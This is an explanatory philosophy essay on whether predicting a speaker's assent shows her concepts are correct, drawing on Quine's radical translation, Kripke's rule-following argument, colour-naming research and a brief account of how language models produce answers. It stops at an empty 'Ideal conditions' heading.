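# Can predicting what a speaker assents to show that their concepts are correct?

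## Assent, judgement and what it means for a concept to be correct

Assent is a speaker's yes, in words or by a nod or a key press, to a sentence that someone puts to them. Its opposite is dissent. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of language have used assent as a starting point for finding out what people mean, because an observer can learn to recognise a yes before understanding anything else the speaker says. If an observer learns to predict when a speaker will assent and when she will dissent, philosophers still disagree about whether he has found out which concept she has and whether she uses it correctly. The question now also arises in practice, because researchers test language models largely by looking at the answers they give.

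Suppose an assistant shows Ana 100 colour chips, one at a time, and asks "Green?" for each. Ana says yes or no. Before each answer, an observer writes down a prediction, and he gets 98 right. What does he now know about her?

The answer depends partly on how he made his predictions. He may have looked at each chip and written down what he would say. Or he may have recorded Ana's answers to the same chips last month and copied them, in which case he could be colour-blind or not know what "green" means. The score is the same either way, but the first method shows that Ana answers as he does, while the second shows only that she answers as she did last month.

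His 98 might show any of four things about Ana, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Her answers follow a pattern: they depend on which chip is in front of her.
2. Her answers express judgements about the chips.
3. The concept she uses in those judgements is the one English speakers call green.
4. She applies that concept correctly.

Each of these can fail while everything above it on the list holds.

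### Four ways for a good prediction to mislead

If Ana tossed a fair coin for every chip, an observer would predict 98 or more of her 100 answers correctly about four times in 10^27 attempts, so luck of that kind can be ignored. A high score is much more likely if she has a response bias, which is a tendency to answer no, or yes, whatever the question says. If Ana is bored and answers by spinning a wheel under the table that comes up "no" nineteen times in twenty, an observer who writes "no" a hundred times will score 98 or better in about 12% of such sessions. He will think he has learned how Ana responds to colours, although her answers don't depend on them. Showing her the same chips again in a new order will reveal the mistake, because her few yeses will land on different chips.

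An observer who has ruled out luck knows something about Ana's dispositions. A disposition to assent is what a speaker would answer if asked in given circumstances, whether or not anyone asks. This definition follows the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), on which a thing is disposed to do something under certain conditions if and only if it would do it if those conditions held. The analysis has well-known problem cases. A glass in thick packing would not break if someone struck it, yet it still seems fragile; the packing masks the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if someone struck it within earshot of a man who hates the noise and tears up any dish that makes it. His reaction mimics a disposition that the dish lacks. Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by arguing that the packed glass is disposed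 to break when struck without packing, not simply when struck.

The same interference can affect Ana's answers. Suppose she has her eyes shut and wears an earpiece connected to a light meter. The meter buzzes for chips that reflect light in a certain band, and she says yes when she hears it because someone is paying her to. Her answers will continue to depend on the chips, but they don't express any judgement of hers about colour.

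To judge is to take something to be so. Different words can express the same judgement, so Ana could have said "sí, es verde" and made the same judgement she made in English. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) states the principle by which we ordinarily infer judgements from words: a normal speaker of English who sincerely and on reflection assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. "Sincerely" rules out lying, acting and irony, and "on reflection" rules out slips and passing confusions. A stronger version adds that a speaker who has no disposition to assent does not have the belief, but it needs an exception for people who keep their views to themselves out of shyness, secrecy or a wish not to offend. In the terms used for the glass, reticence masks a disposition to say yes.

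The most important qualification for Ana is that the speaker be "normal", by which Kripke means that she uses all the words in the sentence in the standard way. This assumption is harmless when we want to learn what someone believes, but we can't use the principle to test whether Ana's "green" means the same as ours, because applying the principle already assumes that it does. Without that assumption, her sincere yes shows that she judges something about the chip, but doesn't show what she judges it to be.

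What she judges depends on her concept. A concept is what a thinker uses to judge that something is, say, green or a rabbit. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views: concepts are representations in the mind, abilities (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about cats), or abstract objects that serve as the meanings of words. If a concept is an ability, the observer sees her use part of it when she judges the chips, but he doesn't see her draw inferences. If it is a mental representation, he sees its effects.

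Some real concepts are close to green but differ from it. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* compares English with Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea. Berinmo speakers use one word, *nol*, for seven colour samples that English speakers divide between green and blue. English speakers call seven other samples, further towards yellow, green, but Berinmo speakers divide these between *nol* and another word, *wor*. So neither concept contains the other. Suppose Ana is a Berinmo speaker who has learned "green" as the English for *nol*. She is sincere and looks carefully, and she says yes when asked whether sky-blue chips are green. The observer with last month's table predicts this and scores 98. The observer who relies on his own eyes can also score 98 if only two of the hundred chips come from the regions where the two concepts differ. He would notice the difference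 if more of the chips came from those regions. The observer with the table would not notice it however many chips were used, unless he compared the table with what English speakers say.

Finally, Ana may have the concept green and get it wrong. Suppose she is red-green colour-blind. In *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming*, 65% of subjects with one common type of colour deficiency and 51% of those with the other used "green" for some lights in the orange or red range. The errors are different for surface colours such as chips. Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro (2021), in *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?*, describe earlier work in which people who lack one of the three types of colour receptor were asked to pick out every green among 102 samples. In the group without the long-wavelength receptor, only 46% of the choices were samples that people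 with normal vision also called green, and 30% were browns. Moreira and colleagues conclude that a speaker can use a colour word consistently but inaccurately. An observer who knows which browns Ana calls green will predict her mistakes as easily as her correct answers.

Someone could deny that these are mistakes and say that Ana has a different concept, green-or-certain-browns, which she applies perfectly. In *Pushing Wittgenstein and Quine Closer Together*, Kemp (2014) raises the general worry that a disposition alone cannot distinguish a person who follows the right rule with certain errors from one who behaves identically but follows a different rule without error. What Ana says about her own answers helps a little in deciding between the two descriptions. Moreira and colleagues also asked 31 colour-blind men how often they would use one colour word where other people use another. The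 men's estimates closely matched the confusions in the pointing task, and they identified brown and green as one of the two hardest pairs. People who know this much about where their use of "green" differs from everyone else's do not seem content with a private concept. But the questions were about naming, and a person can know that others would use a different word without accepting that their own is wrong.

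### Three senses of "correct concept"

The phrase "her concept is correct" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about Ana sometimes mean different ones.

Calling a speaker's concept correct can mean that she has the same concept as her community. Speakers who share a concept need not use the same word for it or agree on every colour chip. *Colour categories are reflected in sensory stages of colour perception* (Forder, He and Franklin, 2017) cites a study in which native speakers of American English could choose from only 11 colour words, and all of them gave the same name to just 31% of 330 samples. Forder and colleagues themselves worked with two groups of British English speakers, one of which reliably called a certain blue-green colour blue while the other reliably called it green. It would be odd to conclude that one group lacks the concept green. So speakers can share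 a concept and still differ in some of their answers. It is hard to say how much they can differ, and whether the agreement that matters is in their utterances or, as Wittgenstein thought, in their judgements.

Calling a speaker's concept correct can also mean that she applies it truly, saying yes to the things that fall under it and no to the rest. The Berinmo speaker does this. The sky-blue chip is *nol*, so the judgement she expresses with the word "green" is true, although an English listener will take her to be expressing a false one. Correctness in this sense requires a fact about what falls under the concept, and with colours that fact is sometimes hard to find. Hansen (2016), in *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, discusses "unique green", a green with no trace of blue or yellow. Observers with normal vision place it anywhere from 490 to 555 nanometres. In one group of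 50, five people put it at 490, fifteen at 503 and two at 517, so a chip that looks pure green to one of them looks slightly bluish or yellowish to most of the others.

Some philosophers say that one location is right, which would make most observers wrong, and that we have no way of knowing which location it is. Others say that the observers don't conflict, because each sets their own standard, as people do when one calls a bath hot and another does not. Hansen finds this comparison weak because, if two people disagree about which of two baths is hotter, one of them has made a mistake, whereas normal observers disagree even about which of two lights is greener, with no obvious mistake on either side. The colour of a lettuce or a tomato is still clear, but a test made up mostly of borderline chips would mark Ana against a standard that may not exist.

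In the third sense, a concept is correct if it is the right one to have. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) collects work on which concepts people should use and how concepts can be defective, whether by getting in the way of good reasoning, doing moral or political harm, or holding up a science. A paint manufacturer might decide that green is too coarse a concept for the factory and divide it into twelve, but Ana could still share the concept of green and apply it without error. The dispute about predicting assent is mainly about the first two senses, sharing a concept and applying it truly. Without some further view about what concepts are for, a record of what people assent to could not show that they ought to use the concepts they do.

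### How a language model comes to answer a question

A language model could take Ana's place. It is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that this piece comes next. The calculation uses a very large number of adjustable values, often many billions, which start out random. Engineers feed the program an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values so that the piece that actually came next becomes a little more probable. After trillions of pieces, the program continues text fluently but is not yet good at answering questions; given one, it may produce five more. So the engineers train it further on sample conversations, on people's ratings of which of two answers is better, and on tasks where software can check the result. This adjusts the values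 so that the kinds of answer that did well become more probable. When someone types "Is grass green?", the program calculates the probabilities for the first piece of a reply, selects one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Some models produce many lines of working before the answer. Many also accept images, so the chips themselves could serve as input. When a model answers "yes" to the grass question, it might have selected that word after giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.08. Anyone with full access to the program can read those figures directly, which nobody can do with Ana.

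### Evidence for meaning, or meaning itself

Many of the disagreements about Ana's 98 answers result from different views of how dispositions relate to meaning. According to the evidential claim, her dispositions to assent are evidence of what she means by "green", much as a fever is evidence of an infection. Evidence can mislead, and the fever isn't what makes it true that she has an infection. The constitutive claim is stronger. It says that her meaning consists in her dispositions, so once they are in place, no further fact about her could make it the case that she meant something else all along.

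Whether a philosopher holds the evidential or the constitutive claim affects what they can say about a second speaker, Bea, who would give the same answer as Ana to any question in any circumstances. Someone who accepts only the evidential claim can say that Bea might still mean something different by "green", while someone who accepts the constitutive claim must deny this. The evidential claim is more modest, but its defenders must still explain what the evidence is evidence for. Quine, who made the best-known case for treating dispositions to assent as evidence, also held the stronger, constitutive claim. On Kemp's account, he identified a person's grasp of language and her beliefs, taken together, with the sum of her linguistic dispositions.

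The constitutive claim is easy to overestimate. It does not turn the observer's 98 successes into knowledge of what Ana means, because he has heard 100 answers, and her dispositions cover every chip in every light, along with a great many sentences other than "Green?". Nor does it make all her answers true. Wikforss (2010), in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, points out that the dispositions which settle a speaker's meaning may include dispositions to accept falsehoods in situations where people reliably go wrong. (She uses "assent" for the inner attitude of belief, so her links run between understanding and judgement, and only through sincerity to the spoken yes.)

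In its crude form, the claim is that understanding a word requires assent to some particular sentence, so that anyone who understands "vixen" accepts "Every vixen is a female fox". Wikforss retells a counterexample from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Peter thinks that "every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he has also come to believe that there are no vixens. He therefore doubts even that all vixens are vixens. He is wrong about both logic and foxes, but he seems to understand the word. Wikforss accepts this but denies that it breaks the link between understanding and assent. On her view, Peter counts as competent because his other beliefs make sense of his odd answer. A speaker who insisted that the three-year-old next door was an adult, with no strange theory to explain it, would not. Her more careful form of the claim is that the whole pattern of assent bears on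 meaning, and that several different patterns can fix the same meaning. For Ana, this would mean that no single chip is decisive. She can call a brown chip green and still mean green, provided that enough of what else she says about the light, her eyesight or the chip makes the answer intelligible as a mistake.

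## Quine's case that dispositions to assent are the evidence for meaning

The American logician and philosopher Quine starts his case from how people learn a language. In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) describes a child who hears others talk, tries out words herself, and gets approval or correction from adults who can see what she is looking at. If she points at a glass of water and says "milk", someone corrects her. Once her words pass every such check, others count her as a competent speaker, whatever goes through her mind between checks. A linguist studying a language no outsider has learned likewise has only the speakers' behaviour and its visible circumstances as evidence. Quine concludes that there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what people can gather from behaviour in observable circumstances.

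Quine's premises are about learning, and his conclusion about meaning doesn't follow from them alone. Palaeontologists learn about dinosaurs only from fossils and other traces, but that doesn't mean dinosaurs were nothing more than traces. Quine's case is helped by the fact that languages, unlike dinosaurs, survive only because people pass them on. If some part of what a parent means by "rabbit" never affected anything the child could observe, the parent could not have taught her that part.

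The child might have been born with it, though. *Quine, publicity, and pre-established harmony* (Kemp, 2017) describes the dispute about this between Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that children have inborn mental equipment specific to language, so that a first language grows in them more than they learn it. Quine answered in 1968 that he needed something inborn too. *How Quine Perceives Perceptual Similarity* (Churchland, 2020) quotes a passage in which he says that a learner must already find some things more alike than others. Otherwise a response rewarded once would attach itself equally to everything that came afterwards. But this can be a general sense of similarity that serves all learning, and it shows in a child's behaviour, for instance in which new animals she calls rabbits. To refute Quine, Chomsky's side would need something inborn that affects what a speaker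 means but never shows in what she would say or do.

### Translating a language from nothing

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines "radical translation" to work out what a linguist could learn from behaviour. The linguist has to translate a language without help from a dictionary, an interpreter or a related language. A rabbit runs past, and the linguist's informant, a local speaker, says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess.

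The linguist can't check the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The informant volunteers only one of them at a time, so listening won't reveal that he would also have agreed to "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in different scenes and see whether the informant says yes or no.

To do this, he needs to know which responses mean yes and which mean no, and he can't rely on gestures, since Turkish ones are nearly the reverse of English ones. Suppose people answer his questions with either "Evet" or "Yok". He repeats the informant's remarks to him, and if this usually gets "Evet", then "Evet" is probably yes. He also tries answering the informant's remarks with each word, and the one that leaves the informant calmer is the better candidate for yes. If everything afterwards goes badly,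 he can drop the guess and start again.

The linguist can now test "Rabbit" as a translation of "Gavagai". He hypothesizes that the informant will say yes to "Gavagai?" in exactly the conditions in which he himself would say yes to "Rabbit?", and likewise for no. He also needs to know that the scene prompts the answer, because if a sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the informant may say yes to it all day, whatever is in front of him. So the linguist asks "Gavagai?", gets a no, produces a rabbit, asks again and gets a yes. Quine admits that in practice a linguist would run a couple of tests to rule out "White" and "Animal" and then settle on "Rabbit".

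### Stimulus meaning

Quine also bases his definition of stimulus meaning on the before-and-after test. He defines it for a given sentence S, speaker, date, and maximum length of stimulation, such as ten seconds.

- The affirmative stimulus meaning of S is the set of every stimulation s for which there is some stimulation s′ such that, if someone presented s′ and asked S, then presented s and asked S again, the speaker would dissent the first time and assent the second.
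- The negative stimulus meaning is the set we get by swapping "assent" and "dissent" in that description.
- The stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of these two sets.

A visual stimulation here is the changing pattern of light that reaches the eyes, and the other senses have equivalents. Quine uses stimulations rather than the rabbit itself because a good fake can produce the same pattern of light as a real rabbit, and a real rabbit produces different patterns from different angles. The sets include stimulations that never occur, since the definition concerns what the speaker would say.

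Six stimulations, mostly adapted from Quine's examples, show how this works for the informant and the linguist.

| Stimulation | Informant, asked "Gavagai?" | Linguist, asked "Rabbit?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rabbit in full view | yes | yes |
| 2. A lifelike papier-mâché rabbit | yes | yes |
| 3. A white goat | no | no |
| 4. Empty grass | no | no |
| 5. A movement in the grass, with a long-winged fly above it | yes | no answer |
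| 6. A blinding flash | no answer | no answer |

Stimulation 1 belongs to the informant's affirmative set because he would say no to "Gavagai" after seeing the goat and yes after then seeing the rabbit. Restricted to these six cases, his stimulus meaning is ({1, 2, 5}, {3, 4}) and the linguist's is ({1, 2}, {3, 4}), with the affirmative set first and the negative set second. They differ on stimulation 5 because of a fly that lives near rabbits, which everyone in the area recognises and the linguist does not. The linguist would still be right to translate "Gavagai" as "Rabbit", because translation requires only that the stimulus meanings match closely.

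When a whole community knows something about rabbits that the linguist doesn't, Quine thinks no experiment could separate that knowledge from what the community means by "Gavagai". If one informant had seen a rabbit in that spot an hour earlier, the linguist could filter out the effect by asking other people on other days. He can't do that with the fly, because all the locals know about it. We could say that the locals mean the same as the linguist and have an extra belief about flies, or that "Gavagai" came to mean something slightly different once everyone had the belief. Quine doesn't think this is a real choice. If he is right, an observer can't always divide a speaker's answers into those that come from her concept and those that come from her beliefs about the world.

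In stimulation 2, both men wrongly say yes to the papier-mâché rabbit, but their answers still count as a match. Quine acknowledges that a linguist who is only matching sentences to scenes has almost no basis for calling any of the informant's answers false. He can do that once he speaks the language well enough to argue. Kripke's sceptic later asked whether dispositions alone could separate correct answers from predictable mistakes.

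### Why "Bachelor" is different from "Rabbit"

The method works best with observation sentences, on which speakers of a language agree when they witness the same scene. In *Word and Object*, a sentence is more observational the more closely its stimulus meanings match across speakers. "Red" scores very high and "Rabbit" a little lower, because people sometimes use background knowledge to recognise a rabbit.

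"Bachelor" scores very low. If we show Ana the face of a man she knows to be unmarried and ask "Bachelor?", she says yes. Bea has never met him and can't answer. Their stimulus meanings for the word may hardly overlap, yet both know what a bachelor is. So a large difference in stimulus meaning does not show that two people have different concepts. A linguist who tried to work out what the sentence means from the faces that prompted a yes would also find nothing in common among them.

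The method works better when applied to a single speaker. Whatever prompts Ana to say yes to "Bachelor?" also prompts her to say yes to "Unmarried man?". Quine imagines a Martian who discovers this by asking people both questions in random scenes, without learning when to apply either expression. The Martian could then predict Ana's answer to one question from her answer to the other every time, without knowing that the questions were about marriage.

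Such a match can also come from a discovery. Quine describes an explorer who uses "Everest" for a peak he has seen from Tibet and "Gaurisanker" for one he has seen from Nepal. When he finds out they are the same mountain, he starts giving the same answers to both names. He has learned a fact about geography, and it would be odd to say he has learned a definition.

### Rabbits or rabbit parts

Suppose "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match perfectly for every possible stimulation, so that the linguist can predict every answer the informant would give to "Gavagai?". Quine argues that the linguist still would not know what the word "gavagai" applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal. It might even name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. Whenever one of these is in view, so are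 the others, or at least a piece of them. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part of one.

Quine argues that the words for identity, number and plurals depend on one another, so a change in how the linguist translates one of them can make up for a change in another. Suppose the linguist points to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks "Is this the same gavagai as that?", and gets a yes. An ear is not a foot, so the answer seems to show that "gavagai" can't apply to rabbit parts. But to ask the question he had to translate some local expression as "is the same as", and he could have translated it as "belongs to the same animal as". In that case he asked whether one rabbit part belonged to the same animal as another, and yes was still the right answer.

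Some logical words are easier to identify from assent and dissent. An expression works as "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns the speaker's yes into a no and his no into a yes. An expression works as "and" if he assents to the combined sentence exactly when he would assent to each part. "All" has no such test, since the truth of "All rabbits are timid" depends on which objects "rabbit" applies to.

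Quine later gave a general method for producing rival interpretations, which works for English too. It uses a rule *f* that pairs each object with a different one and never pairs two objects with the same one. For instance, *f*(x) could be the whole universe except x. We then reinterpret "Flopsy" as a name for *f*(Flopsy), and "is white" as applying to *f*(x) exactly when x is white. "Flopsy is white" is now about nearly the whole universe, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. If we treat every name and predicate this way, every sentence keeps its truth value and no speaker's disposition to assent changes.

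This result, called the inscrutability of reference, concerns words. Quine stressed, in reply to readers who thought the example showed more, that "Gavagai" as a whole sentence translates firmly as "There's a rabbit". He also held a stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, on which two complete translation manuals could fit all of a people's dispositions and still give conflicting translations of some whole sentences. He conceded that he had no real example of this, since hardly anyone will translate the same language from scratch twice.

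The inscrutability of reference alone shows that predicting everything a speaker assents to does not settle which concept he uses. *Rabbit* and *undetached rabbit part* are different concepts, and a perfect record of the informant's answers to "Gavagai?" fits both. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which one the informant uses, but someone who thinks there is should conclude that his assents are incomplete evidence for it.

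One could object that "rabbit" is the simpler hypothesis and that people usually talk about whole animals. Physicists count simplicity in favour of a theory, and it isn't obvious why linguists shouldn't. Quine agrees that the linguist will choose "rabbit", and has no objection. But he thinks the linguist then imposes about as much as he discovers, because there is nothing beyond the fit with behaviour for the translation to get right. This reply depends on the argument from learning. If children are born with a tendency to take new nouns as applying to whole animals, Chomsky's side could say that this tendency makes "rabbit" mean rabbit. A follower of Quine could answer that the reinterpretation leaves everything such a child would say unchanged, so the tendency adds no evidence for one interpretation over another. Critics said that Quine's conclusion came from his behaviourism. He agreed,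 but replied that linguists, unlike psychologists, have to be behaviourists, since speakers themselves had only behaviour to learn from.

### Two speakers with different nerves

To say that "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning for the informant as "Rabbit" has for the linguist, we have to know when two people undergo the same stimulation. Quine soon moved the stimulation from the light at the eye to the sensory receptors, the nerve endings that respond to light, sound and touch. This made the comparison harder, because no two people share a receptor. Calling their stimulations similar assumes that their receptors have a similar layout, and a difference in layout shouldn't stop them from meaning the same thing. *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (George, 2004) quotes Quine's worry from the 1960s, "What will we do when we get to Mars?" Martians might have quite different senses, but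 we shouldn't assume that we could never talk to them.

In *The Roots of Reference* (1974), Quine says that we have all learned to apply "red" to blood, tomatoes and boiled lobsters, and that it doesn't matter whether we have the same sensation when we see them. This reliance on public objects seems to avoid the difficulty, but Kemp points out that the same book defines stimulus meaning by the firing of each person's own receptors. Quine therefore needed a way to call a sentence observational for a whole community without comparing one member's receptors with another's.

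In 1981 Quine tried defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time. A sentence was observational for Ana if she gave the same verdict on it whenever the same set of her receptors fired, and observational for a community if it was observational for every member. Lars Bergström noticed that this definition counted some sentences as observational for a community even though its members disagreed on them. Quine's example was a fisherman's "I just felt a nibble". Each fisherman answers consistently, but their answers can differ because each is reporting on his own line.

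Davidson had proposed placing the stimulus farther out than the receptors, at the nearest cause that two speakers share, such as a rabbit. Quine rejected this because he wanted to explain how people get from the firing of their receptors to talk about rabbits, and so could not assume rabbits at the start. He also objected that "It's raining" has no single object to serve as the stimulus, and he found the idea of a shared "situation" too vague.

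In *Pursuit of Truth*, first published in 1990, Quine gave up matching stimulations between people. "Rabbit" has its stimulus meaning for the linguist, "Gavagai" has its own for the informant, and the linguist connects the two by imagining himself in the informant's position and asking what he would say. Quine also closed Bergström's loophole by requiring members of the group to give the same verdict when they witness the same occasion. But without shared stimulus meanings, the translation of "Gavagai" lost some of its special standing. The remaining matter of fact, he said, was how smoothly people converse and deal with one another when they use a translation. He had not explained why imagining oneself in someone else's position works so well.

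Quine gave an explanation in essays from 1995 onwards, including "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996). In *Preestablished Harmony* (2016), written in 1995, he describes a harmony between different people's standards of perceptual similarity that comes from natural selection. He took the title phrase from Leibniz, who thought God had arranged for minds and bodies to stay coordinated without affecting each other.

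On Kemp's account, we compare each person's stimulations only with that person's other stimulations. Suppose Ana and Bea see a rabbit on Monday and another on Tuesday. Ana's receptors fire in patterns A1 and A2, and Bea's in B1 and B2. Ana's responses show whether A1 and A2 are alike for her, and Bea's show whether B1 and B2 are alike for her. If the same events keep producing stimulations that are alike for Ana and stimulations that are alike for Bea, this is evidence that they share standards of similarity, however different their nerves are. They would share these standards because natural selection has led people with similar needs, living in the same environment, to notice a rabbit and ignore a random patch of sky.

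This explains well why the linguist's guess about "Gavagai" tends to succeed. The definition could even apply to a Martian who grouped events as we do, although shared ancestry could not explain that match. Shared inheritance explains much less about shared concepts. Berinmo and English speakers presumably inherit much the same colour vision, but they draw the boundary between colours in different places. Inherited standards also vary within a population, as the colour-blind men's choices of "green" samples showed. And agreement that comes from natural selection need not be agreement on the truth, since a whole species could share a tendency to make the same mistake.

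The comparison also depends on treating Monday's rabbit and Tuesday's as events of the same kind, which the person making the comparison does by his own standards. Quine could accept this, because he never tried to justify our view of the world from outside it. But it makes his position look closer to Davidson's, in which events in the shared environment take the role that Quine once gave to matching stimulations. George thinks Quine did end up there, though he expects Quine would have denied changing his mind and said that nerves were only ever meant to explain why translation succeeds. Kemp disagrees, and reads the late Quine as still locating the basic facts about language in individuals. On either reading, someone studying Ana can compare her answers with the scenes in front of her without examining her nerves.

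### What makes a response a yes

So far we have assumed that the observer can recognise assent. George objects that Quine never explains what makes a response count as assent. "Yes" and "oui" are different sounds, and a nod isn't a sound. Quine at one point described responses as activity in the muscles, but different speakers have different muscle fibres, just as they have different receptors. If we say that a response is assent when the speaker intends to agree, we rely on the kind of mental fact that Quine wanted to do without. Repeating the informant's remarks back to him helps the linguist find the word for yes, but we still wouldn't know what assent is.

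George considers defining assent as whatever translates as "yes" in a manual that allows smooth conversation. But then we can't be sure that "Evet" means yes until we have translated the whole language, including the theoretical parts where Quine thinks several translations may be equally good. That is a problem for observation sentences, which are supposed to be a child's first step into language and the common ground between scientists with different theories.

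Quine can reply that the linguist guesses which response means yes and finds out from later conversations whether the guess works. This is how any hypothesis is tested, and it may be all that a working linguist needs. But then observation sentences no longer have a secure translation of their own, and George points out that a few years later Quine was again saying that they did.

Gerald Massey devised a translation scheme, which Quine discusses, that shows how much depends on identifying yes and no correctly. Massey treats every sentence that people volunteer as one they are denying, and swaps "and" with "or" and "all" with "some" to compensate. "Gavagai" then means "There's no rabbit", and an informant who sees a rabbit and says "Gavagai" is denying that there is no rabbit. "Evet" would have to mean no rather than yes. Quine dismisses the scheme because it reverses, for no good reason, the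 usual practice of taking people to affirm what they volunteer. He is surely right that no linguist should adopt it. But the usual practice assumes that speakers generally say what they accept as true, and an observer needs this assumption before he can count anything as a yes. Davidson later built this assumption into the method by starting from the attitude of holding a sentence true.

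## Whether dispositions, a speaker's or a community's, fix correct use

Quine's linguist had almost no basis for telling an informant's correct answers from his predictable mistakes. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that a speaker's dispositions don't determine which of her answers are correct, so even someone who knew everything she would say in every situation could not use that knowledge to tell her correct answers from her mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein held anything like it.

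Kripke argues against a version of the constitutive claim called the dispositional theory. On this theory, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum whenever someone asks for one, and to mean green by "green" is to be disposed to apply the word to green things and nothing else. The theory also covers assent, since a speaker who would answer "125" to "What is 68 + 57?" would normally say yes to "Is it 125?" and no to "Is it 5?".

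Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, rejects the theory but explains its appeal with an invented word. Suppose people use "karatakai" for the colour of a certain ripe fruit, and then see a shade that is new to all of them. Their past use can't settle whether the new shade is karatakai, but they were already disposed to say yes or no. So the theory gives definite answers about new cases, and it relies only on dispositions, which are as ordinary as the fragility of a glass. It would also explain why an observer who learns when Ana says yes seems to be learning what she means.

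### Plus and quus

Suppose Ana has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out, checks it and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He claims that by "+" she has always meant a different function, quus, which Kripke defines like this:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

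Plus and quus give the same result for all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. If Ana had answered all of those sums, and an observer had predicted every answer, the record would fit both functions. Colour words raise the same problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the concept grue, which in one version applies to green things until some date, such as 2100, and to blue things after that. Ana's answers about the colour chips fit grue as well as green.

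The sceptic admits that his story about quus is wild and surely false, but asks which fact about Ana makes it false. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, stresses that the problem is not a lack of evidence, because Ana may cite any fact about her past behaviour, her mind or her body, as if she knew them all. If all these facts together don't show that she meant plus, then nothing about her made it true that she did. Kripke's sceptic therefore allows more facts than Quine, who allowed only behaviour and its visible circumstances.

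If Ana says that she learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" as he reinterpreted "+", along with any words she uses to explain it. The argument also extends from words to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of a desire to smoke one kind of cigar, which smoking another kind would not satisfy. Since thoughts, like words, fit some things and not others, the sceptic can ask what makes them fit those things. So if his argument holds for the word "green", it probably holds for the concept green as well.

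According to the dispositional theory, Ana meant addition by "+" because, before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was disposed to answer 125 and not 5. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, that some are dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what she will say, whereas the question is what she ought to say.

### Finite dispositions and predictable mistakes

Ana would need more than 63,000 years to hear two numbers of a trillion digits each read aloud at one digit a second, so she isn't disposed to give any answer when asked to add them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a function it calls skaddition, which gives the sum for numbers small enough for Ana to have some disposition to add them, and 5 for all larger ones. Every answer she is disposed to give fits both plus and skaddition, so her dispositions can't make it the case that she means plus.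 This is called the finitude objection, though Guardo points out that the name is slightly misleading, because she could have infinitely many dispositions and still have none about numbers too large for her to add. The objection also applies outside arithmetic. As Boghossian says, if Ana means horse by "horse", the word applies to any horses on Alpha Centauri, whether or not she could ever get there.

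The error objection starts from the fact that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Ana never remembers to carry the one. Asked for 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, adds 6 and 5, and announces 115. An observer who knows her habit will predict this answer, but we would say that she means plus and has added badly. The dispositional theory rules this out because it determines which function she means from the answers she is disposed to give. Those answers fit a function on which 68 and 57 make 115, so the theory implies that she means that function and has computed it without error.

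For words like "horse", philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg 2025) adapts a case of Boghossian's in which someone sees cows in a field on a dark, foggy night and calls them horses. If Ana would do the same, she would apply "horse" to some cows as well as to horses.

| What Ana sees | Her answer to "Horse?" | Is it a horse? | Is it a horse, or a cow on a dark, foggy night? |
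|---|---|---|---|
| A horse in daylight | yes | yes | yes |
| A cow in daylight | no | no | no |
| A horse on a dark, foggy night | yes | yes | yes |
| A cow on a dark, foggy night | yes | no | yes |

Her answers match the last column in every row. If her dispositions fix what she means, she means *horse, or cow on a dark, foggy night*, so she was right about the cows. The same reasoning turns any predictable mistake into the correct use of some wider concept, as with the colour-blind speaker and *green-or-certain-browns*.

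### What Ana will say and what she ought to say

Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to the dispositional theory reduce to the one about "ought". If Ana means plus, she ought to answer 125, even on a day when she will answer 115. Her dispositions determine only what she will answer, which doesn't imply anything about what she should answer.

How damaging this is depends on how we understand "ought". Kripke's readers have often taken him to mean that Ana ought to answer 125 whether or not she wants to get the sum right. That kind of obligation does seem impossible to derive from a disposition, but it is doubtful that meaning creates such obligations. Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, thinks Wikforss and Kathrin Glüer have successfully argued that it does not.

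Boghossian understands the point more modestly. If "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to everything else. Ana may have good reason to lie and call a brown chip green, perhaps to win a bet, but the word still doesn't apply to the chip. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it already requires a theory of what meaning consists in to explain why some of her answers are correct and others aren't, whether or not she has any duty to give the correct ones.

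### Ideal conditions

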